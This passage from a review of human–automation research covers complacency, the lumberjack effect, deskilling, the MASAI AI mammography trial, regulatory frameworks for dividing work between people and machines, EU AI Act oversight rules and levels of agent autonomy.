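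A more drastic change is to withhold the machine's answer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some of these also received an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. A final group had the tools but no recommendation, which is close to what Woods wanted.

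Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with only the tools took an average of 48.5 seconds to decide, while those with a simple recommendation took 28.9 seconds. A manager who looked only at these figures would choose the recommendation.

Benk and Miller object that this overlooks how people reached their decisions. With all three kinds of recommendation, people needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, and they needed the least when an explanation was added. People who had only the tools needed about as much evidence as those without help. In a criminal investigation, a lower standard of evidence could lead to more false accusations even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

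Their concern is reasonable, but "bias" may be the wrong word for this shift. On their measure, zero is neutral, and the estimated baseline was 1.16, which is very strict. The recommendations moved people 0.19 to 0.34 closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a false theme than to miss a real one, which hardly matters in a word puzzle. The experiment provides stronger evidence that recommendations change people's standards than that withholding recommendations improves decisions.

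### Knowing when to overrule the machine

Designers can also try to make a machine's mistakes easier to recognise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the confidence figures were more informative, people using the advice were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone. On a scale from 0.5, where confidence carries no information, to 1, each increase of 0.1 went with about 2 more percentage points of accuracy relative to the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

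Displaying a confidence figure is not enough. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that, on average, neither confidence figures nor explanations significantly affected synergy. An uninformative figure does not help people choose which answers to reject, and an average over informative and uninformative figures would hide the benefit of the informative ones.

Feedback might help people learn when the machine is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found signs that pairs did better when people received explanations and learned whether their decisions had been right. The researchers classified the experiments afterwards instead of assigning feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments might explain the pattern. Feedback is easier to provide in a laboratory than in a clinic, where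 a doctor may never find out what happened to a patient.

A designer can also give the person a separate part of the job instead of asking them to review every answer. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the subtasks in advance. They showed an average gain over the better of the person and the machine working alone, but with so few results, the interval around that average ran from a moderate loss to a large gain. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour again had better results. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this one as an idea to test in further experiments.

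If that lead holds up, Woods would be right that people should do more than approve a machine's answers, but one of the more promising alternatives would be function allocation, which would be awkward for him.

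## Can people take over when automation fails?

A person who adds little to a machine's everyday answers may still be worth employing in case it fails. Many operators have their jobs for this reason. This works only if they notice the failure, understand it in time and can still do the task themselves.

### Failures that busy people miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined whether people notice when automation fails. As in the 1996 experiment on ten minutes of manual control, participants steered and managed fuel in half-hour sessions and had to catch the engine malfunctions that an automatic system missed.

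For some people, the automation always handled the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others, the share alternated between these levels every ten minutes. The first group caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions the automation missed, while the second caught about 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The alternating automation handled about 72 per cent of malfunctions on average, between the two constant levels, so its average reliability cannot explain why people watched it more closely. The changes may have reminded them that it could fail. Manufacturers would not lower a product's reliability every ten minutes to give such reminders, but managers can plant test faults, much as airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags.

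When people only had to watch the engines, they detected the failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The half-hour sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for longer than that, but they show that competing work, as well as boredom, can cause poor monitoring.

Parasuraman and Manzey's account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) centers on competition for attention, in which a busy operator shifts limited attention from the automated task to the manual ones. They found that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. They also connected it with automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine has not prompted them. A person can look at the correct reading and still not take it in, like the 737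 pilots who looked at a display without noticing that its markings had disappeared.

Giving less attention to a reliable machine can be reasonable. Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor instruments, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as the machine's reliability warrants will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to measure how often people look and compare it with how often they should. The 1993 experiment measured only whether people detected malfunctions. But at the lower reliability setting, the automation missed nearly half the malfunctions, and it is hard to see how neglecting the engines then could have been sensible.

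### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment on what happens when people trust automation that then goes wrong. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts use, past obstacles to a target. They had to judge the arm's position from three camera views, which is difficult. One group steered by hand. A second did too, but with an orange line on the screen that showed how far they were from the correct path. For the third group, an autopilot followed the line.

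The automation worked correctly during hours of practice and the first six trials. On the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Autopilot users had done best until then, but they did worst on this trial. The line had helped less than the autopilot in normal trials, but it also did much less harm when it was wrong.

Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, looked for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes in a form that an ordinary meta-analysis could use, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results instead.

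Suppose an experiment compares three designs, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. The designs get ranks of 1, 2 and 3 for their degree of automation, and 1.5, 1.5 and 3 for performance. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree, from +1 if they match exactly to −1 if they run in opposite directions. Here it is 0.82. Onnasch and colleagues calculated this figure for each experiment and averaged the results:

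| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As the degree of automation increased, routine performance generally improved, while awareness and performance after a breakdown got worse. Workload also fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

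These figures measure how consistently more automation went with better or worse results, but not how large the differences were. In the example, tau would be 0.82 whether the most automated design improved performance by 2 per cent or by 50. An experiment too small to detect a real difference would count as a zero. A designer therefore cannot use the averages to judge whether a gain in normal work justifies the loss in a breakdown.

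The decline was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both by Manzey, Onnasch and Reichenbach. The robotic arm experiment supports this result, since its autopilot chose actions and its orange line did not.

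One explanation is that people remember actions less well when they did not choose them. Onnasch and colleagues also suspected a loss of awareness, but their evidence is partly circular because they could count overlooking an automation failure or following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. Wickens later described the awareness effect as weak and noted that the correlation did not prove a cause.

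Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, though earlier experiments had led some researchers to hope for one. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when a poor takeover would have serious consequences. This supports the caution about automating decisions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens urged in 2000.

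### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning had already objected that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone but students. Only one of those four measured how well people took over after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure, either by hand or with a computer that guided them at one of three higher degrees of automation. During the work, a valve failed to close.

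Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to people who design complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, pointing out that the valve had failed but the computer guiding the crews had not. A researcher testing whether drivers depend too much on satellite navigation would have to make it give wrong directions, because a puncture would reveal very little about that. A computer that is still working may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more automation may help more.

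This is the most damaging objection, and an earlier paper by the two critics partly supports it. In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning listed what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, where they reported no effect. By 2020 they treated the stuck valve as a failure and, according to Wickens and colleagues, said they had no measure of routine performance. Without one, the experiment could not show whether crews did better in normal work but worse in a failure.

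The two sides also disagreed about how to measure awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had crews judge how important various plant measurements were at a given moment, whereas the usual method is to stop the simulation and ask about the current state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning may have found a real improvement, but it may be in knowing what to look at rather than in knowing the plant's current state.

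The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. That is defensible, since people can misjudge their own performance. But only eight crews worked through the conditions in each order, so a moderate decline in performance could have gone undetected. If so, the operators may have noticed something that the performance measures were too coarse to detect.

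Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, answered that researchers were defining failure too narrowly, and reviewed three aviation events that did not fit that definition. The *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system misled the crew while working as its designers had intended. Experiments that include only complete breakdowns would miss accidents like this one. A stuck valve is different, because the crew's aid was still giving correct guidance.

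The crews' training may also explain the result. A licensed operator has years of experience and regular simulator practice, works in a team, and understands the plant independently of the computer. A student in a laboratory has a few hours of training, much of it with the automation switched on. If training makes the difference, the trade-off exists, but an employer can reduce it with expensive training. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise mattered, but they had too few experts to tell.

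Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures for a nuclear plant and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and lower workload but reduced awareness, so the nuclear setting itself does not seem to remove the trade-off. The evidence for the lumberjack effect is reasonably good for people with brief training, but few studies have tested how licensed crews cope when their own automation gives wrong guidance.

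### Slower to step in

Researchers use the term "return-to-manual performance" for how well a person does a task after the automation that was doing it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured it in 204 students who controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods.

Half the students had automation that found pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close and moved one of them to a new altitude. The other half had automation that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. These students had to work out which of these pairs were in conflict and move one aircraft themselves. Both kinds of automation dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

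Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the separation the students had to maintain. But they resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group. The students with the highlighting raised more false alarms, perhaps because it also marked pairs that would pass safely.

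Students relying on the more automated version had a longer delay but the same success rate, which suggests that they noticed failures late but usually in time. Where failures become irreversible within seconds, the same delay would cause more disasters. The automation also missed one conflict in five, far more than an employer would tolerate. People who had seen no failure for a year might do much worse.

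Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a poor takeover before it happened. They paused the simulation every three minutes and had the students rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on ten-point scales. The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student's workload rating was above their own average. At one point above average, a student who normally resolved 80 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 70 per cent. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect.

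In the 2025 experiment, people resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual. The same group's earlier experiment had found that higher trust made people slower to step in, but most of its results did not reappear in 2025. An adaptive system that returned work to people whenever trust rose would therefore have relied on a pattern that the next experiment did not confirm. Workload looks more useful as a trigger, but it did not predict takeovers in the earlier experiment.

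### Skills after years of automation

People can become inattentive within 20 minutes in a laboratory, but the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted takes longer to develop. Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for this loss in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had worried about both kinds of skill. On this evidence, a few minutes of hand-flying on each trip would not protect the mental skills, which fade more. The researchers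 had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

A recent before-and-after comparison comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would later turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using such a program at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

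The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

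The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means they would find an adenoma in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The bottom row of the table shows that detection *with* the AI was also lower than it had been before the AI arrived, which lost skill does not easily explain. The program was meant to raise detection, so something else may have changed, such as the kind of patients who came. The doctors may also have been more hurried, since they performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first.

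Even if the AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the program to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. This would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and might be easier to reverse. A missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient, but the hospital would need a different remedy.

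A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing both groups without it on similar patients. If the AI group did worse at first but recovered within a few days, habit would be the more likely cause. A lasting difference would be good evidence of lost skill. Until somebody runs such a trial, the Polish study is a reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, since most would not otherwise discover a decline until the AI was unavailable.

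### Letting people see what the machine is doing

Lowering the degree of automation keeps people practised, but it also gives up some of the benefit of automation. Wickens hoped that "transparency" could avoid this tradeoff by improving people's response to failures without sacrificing performance when the machine is right.

"Transparency" has two opposite meanings in this research. In one sense, a remote-controlled robot is transparent if the operator can forget the machinery and feel present at the distant site. The other sense, which matters for takeovers, is close to the observability that Christoffersen and Woods asked for, except that people can also see why the machine acts as it does.

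Wickens reports an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Its advice was perfect for several blocks of traffic, but then it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Standard radar displays show traffic from above, which makes such a mistake hard to see if the aircraft is climbing or descending. Half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes.

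People without the extra side-view display did much worse when the aid first failed. The display prevented much of this loss, slightly improved performance when the aid was right, and raised awareness in both cases. This is encouraging, particularly because the participants had relevant experience. But the display showed the traffic that the advice was about, without explaining how the aid had reached that advice. Controllers might benefit from seeing altitudes even without automation, so the experiment supports giving people the means to check advice more than it supports explaining the machine's reasoning. Wickens also acknowledged that the full test remained to be done, because the experiment had not included failures of less automated aids.

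van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, more than half of them on military tasks such as supervising drones. They found promising effects on awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Some experiments had people only monitor a machine, but the conclusion does not extend the benefit to them. That is a significant gap, because someone who only monitors is in the position where complacency is most likely.

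If complacency is a matter of attention, a display can help only when somebody looks at it. In the air traffic experiment, the controllers had to accept or reject each recommendation, which gave them a reason to look. A plant operator who is busy elsewhere while the automation runs has no such reason and might not read even a clearer screen. van de Merwe and colleagues also note that earlier reviews found no consistent improvement as designers added information. Designers would probably do better to find and display the one fact operators need to spot a likely error, such as altitude in the air traffic experiment, than to display everything the machine is calculating.

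### Rescues that leave no accident to investigate

Most of this evidence concerns failures that researchers planned. Accident reports cover real failures, but they are a biased record of how well people respond because they leave out flights where the crew dealt with a malfunction and landed normally. Those malfunctions may be recorded only in a note for the mechanics.

Suppose 1,000 flights have a malfunction that would cause a crash if nobody acted. The crews save 990 of them. Ten crash, and investigators find that the crew made a mistake in eight of those. The accident reports will show that human error contributed to 80 per cent of crashes, but they won't include the 99 per cent of emergencies that crews handled successfully. Removing the crews in this example would cause 990 more crashes, yet a reader who sees only the reports might conclude that the aircraft would be safer without them.

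NASA researchers have tried to estimate how often pilots handle problems successfully, which accident records leave out. Holbrook and colleagues, in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), started from worldwide figures for 2007 to 2016, when airline jets made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. They used the common estimate that human error plays a part in 80 per cent of accidents, or about 310 of the 388. In 2013, a US working group on flight-deck automation had used data from observers who ride in cockpits to estimate that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. That would be about 49 million flights over the decade, or more than 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

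This ratio is useful as a break-even point. If more than about 1 in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have become an accident without the crew, then crews prevented more accidents than they contributed to. The ratio does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they helped to cause. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a faulty indicator for which the crew follows a short checklist, and others might have been harmless without any action.

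That seems a low threshold, and current airliners would very probably do worse without their crews. But engineers designed those aircraft expecting pilots to handle certain faults. If engineers built an aircraft to fly without a crew, they would have to automate many of those responses, and some of the 49 million malfunctions would no longer need a person. Some accidents that involve human error would also have happened with a machine in control, so removing pilots would not necessarily prevent all 310.

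Automation prevents accidents that go uncounted too. When an automatic warning keeps an aircraft from flying into a hillside, there is no crash to investigate. A fair comparison would need to count the accidents prevented by people and by automation. One way to do this is to replay a random sample of real malfunctions in a simulator, with crews responding in some runs and only the automation in others. The sample would have to be very large to include the rare malfunctions that matter most, unless researchers chose more of the dangerous ones and weighted the results to correct for it.

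The estimate also suggests that pilots, unlike the students who missed failures in the laboratory, regularly deal with malfunctions. If one flight in five has a malfunction, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year deals with about 80 of them. Most do not involve wrong guidance from the autopilot, so they are poor preparation for that failure, but they do give the pilot regular practice at diagnosing problems and deciding what to do. An operator in a plant that almost never fails would need a simulator to get that practice.

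## How tasks are divided in practice

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Nearly all the women they check are free of cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Software can now read the same images, so each programme has to decide which part of the work to give it. A large trial in Sweden measured the results of one way of dividing the work.

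### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the scan with the marks hidden. For roughly the 1 per cent of scans with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding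 was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made every final decision.

| | Two readings, no AI | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 93 | 82 |

The radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 per cent fewer readings and hardly any extra false alarms. The trial team assumed that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, which puts the saving at about 970 hours of a radiologist's time.

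The bottom row shows interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They tend to be aggressive, so screening programmes aim to minimise them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and narrowly did so. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the confidence interval also allows for a modest increase.

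Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found later or would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of the main non-invasive type, which is the most likely to be harmless. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would be good evidence that the program led to earlier detection.

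The trial did not test Woods's criterion, because the program did not read any group's scans on its own. The trial also had no group in which a single radiologist read scans without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the score, the marks or the instructions.

But the radiologists did more than approve the program's output. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed the first 80,033 women. The program put 490 women's scans in the highest-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the actual total of 861. Some of those 301 women may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the analysis was done too early to count such cases.

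### Applying a Fitts list

A designer who starts from a Fitts list would note that the program applies the same rules to the last scan of the day as to the first, while the radiologist can judge an unusual finding and consider the symptoms a woman describes. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of stored scans in which such programs were about as accurate as breast radiologists or better. The list therefore favours giving the program the search for suspicious spots and leaving radiologists the doubtful cases and the conversations with patients.

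Someone who wants to remove people from screening could propose letting the program clear low-risk scans alone. In the interim analysis, 30,464 scans scored between 1 and 7, and radiologists found only six cancers in them, out of 244 in the whole AI group. Skipping these readings would have cut the radiologists' remaining work by about two-thirds and missed up to six cancers. A screening programme might save more lives by using that time for women at higher risk, but the trial did not test this, and it is uncertain whether the law allows a program to read scans alone.

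The list would probably not have led a designer to the MASAI arrangement. A designer using it compares people and machines on a whole task, such as reading a mammogram, and gives that task to one of them. Most of MASAI's reduction in readings came from treating some mammograms differently from others. The list also doesn't cover what the radiologist should see, or when.

### Applying the four-stage procedure

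A designer who follows Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would rate the automation of each stage separately. A radiographer takes the images, so acquiring information involves little automation. Analysing the images involves a lot, since the program scores every scan and marks suspicious spots. A radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, and the clinic's staff carry out the recall. This looks like the cautious design that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended, with heavy automation of information and very little of decisions.

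In MASAI, the program also decides by itself how many radiologists should read each scan, and nobody approves that decision. A designer who listed only the recall decision would overlook the most automated part of the system.

The designer then estimates the effects on people. Workload clearly falls, but radiologists may become complacent. In the interim analysis, they found about one cancer per 1,000 scans in the single-reading group, compared with one per 200 under standard screening. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful over-reliance on the program, but warned that it could develop as radiologists come to trust it. Skill could also decline, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. The designer might therefore keep MASAI's rule of reading first without the marks, schedule some sessions without AI, and plant a few old scans with known cancers among the low-risk ones.

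Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence radiologists, so not every effect it has on them is complacency. In the interim results, one scan in 14 with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 for scores of 1 to 7. Signal detection theory implies that a radiologist should recall a woman on weaker evidence when the score is 10 than when it is 7 or below. This adjustment also makes it harder to catch a cancer that the program has wrongly scored as low risk, so it is worth measuring how often that happens.

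### Analysing what each side needs from the other

In an interdependence analysis, the designer asks how the radiologist and the program can help each other. Woods would first have asked what was hindering the work. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Part of the problem was that radiologists overlooked visible cancers, so marking the image is a sensible way to help.

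The program analyzes only the image, so people have to account for anything else. In the AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A woman with a lump can have a low score, so the designer should show the radiologist her symptoms beside the score.

The program failed to score 368 scans in the trial, and these went to standard reading, as the protocol required. A longer breakdown would be more serious, because a clinic that had cut its reading staff in line with the trial's savings would have only about 56 per cent of the capacity it needed to return to two readings per scan.

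Software updates can also disrupt how tasks are divided. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one, on Norwegian scans. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the newer version gave 93.5 per cent a score of 10, up from 87.1 per cent, but it did no better on interval cancers. The update is an improvement overall, but it changes which scans get a second radiologist. Radiologists who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong would have to learn this again for the new one.

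### Where the methods disagree

The three methods lead to different advice on questions that a screening programme has to settle:

| Question | Fitts list | Four-stage procedure | Interdependence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the lowest-risk scans? | The program, if it is at least as accurate | A radiologist, because a wrong decision could be fatal | Either, if somebody also checks the woman's symptoms |
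| When should the radiologist see the program's result? | No advice | After a first look, to limit complacency | When it reveals something the radiologist might overlook |
| What if the program stops working? | No advice | Radiologists need practice without it | The clinic also needs spare readers and a rule for unscored scans |

Researchers have answered the second question in different ways. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which the program acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists did not see its results. A scan that the program scored high enough went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither human reader had picked it out. This keeps the opinions independent, as Woods would want from a redundant arrangement. MASAI instead used the program to influence the radiologists.

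Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers when a program supported a single reader. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from the way radiologists used its results. The studies also had different patients and procedures, so the comparison is weak evidence that showing radiologists the score helps. A trial could settle the question by using the same program for all the women and hiding its results from the radiologists for half of them.

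Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that starting takes little more than adding the software to existing IT systems. Installation may be that simple, but a clinic also has to plan for breakdowns, updates and staff losing skills, which are easy to leave out of a budget.

### The nuclear regulator's review

A screening programme has some freedom to choose its method, but a company that wants to build a nuclear plant in the United States must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) describes how NRC staff review the company's human-factors work. The previous edition, NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, divides that work into twelve elements, starting with planning and lessons from existing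 plants, continuing through function allocation, task analysis, staffing and training, and ending with tests of the design and monitoring of the people who use it.

*Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) explains that US nuclear guidance lets an applicant assign responsibility for a function to personnel, automation or a combination of the two. The applicant first breaks the plant's goals into functions and links these to the plant's systems, then divides the responsibility. This part of the review comes from the tradition of Fitts and of Parasuraman and Wickens. It assumes that a designer can describe the work well enough in advance to divide it, which Dekker and Woods denied.

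Other parts of the review are closer to Woods. Applicants must consider the operators' duty to monitor automatic functions and take over when those functions fail, so the review covers some of the work that automation creates. Before the plant opens, operating crews also run realistic scenarios in a simulator, which tests the people, software and equipment together. This matches his demand that engineers judge the whole system, but the crew and its computers only have to meet the plant's safety requirements, not do better than the computers would alone.

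The final tests take place after the company has designed the displays, written the procedures and planned the training around the allocation of tasks. If a crew struggles because that allocation was poor, changing a label or adding a training session is much cheaper than dividing the work again. Testing crews on a rough simulation early on would make it easier to act on Dekker and Woods's warning.

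### The aviation regulator's classes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by how they share work with people. The *EASA Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) has three levels, each with two classes:

| Class | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under a person's direction |
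| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, making some decisions under supervision |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, while a person can step in if it raises an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision |

Level 1 follows the four-stage model closely, and the boundary between 1A and 1B falls where analysis ends and decisions begin. Level 2 draws on research on teamwork. In 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the designer has divided the tasks in advance. In 2B, which it calls collaboration, the person and the AI can divide the work again as the situation changes, so they need a shared understanding of the situation. Klein, Woods and colleagues had called this shared understanding common ground.

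Class 3A depends on a person responding well to a sudden alert, which the takeover experiments suggest is one of the hardest things to ask of somebody who has not been involved. One product can also belong to several classes, the same weakness that airlines found in levels of automation. If a health regulator borrowed the scheme, MASAI's marks would fall into class 1A, but the automatic choice between one reader and two would be much closer to Level 3. Regulators would do better to classify each function rather than each product.

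### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that the act treats as high-risk, such as programs that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

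These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The second group would normally include a medical device such as a mammography program.

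The legal requirement for authority addresses half of Woods's double bind. An employer can give a recruiter written permission to overrule the software and still blame her whenever the software's candidate turns out to have been the better choice. She would then have the authority the law requires and a strong reason not to use it. An inspector could check for this by comparing how the employer treats staff after a mistaken override and after a mistaken approval.

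The warning about automation bias comes from research by Parasuraman and his colleagues, but it covers only over-reliance on machines. The kidney specialists who worked with GPT-5 mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice. Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since Parasuraman and Manzey found it even in experts.

For programs that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is redundancy in Woods's sense, and it has the weakness he described, because two people who look at the same blurred picture beside the same suggested name may well make the same mistake. The article also doesn't require evidence that overseers improve the results, so a provider can comply by having a person who is able to intervene, even if that person's interventions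 do more harm than good.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, editing files and running code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that is left to the user. They illustrate them with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

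| Level | The user's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and share out the work, and the user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for advice and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
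| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off. |

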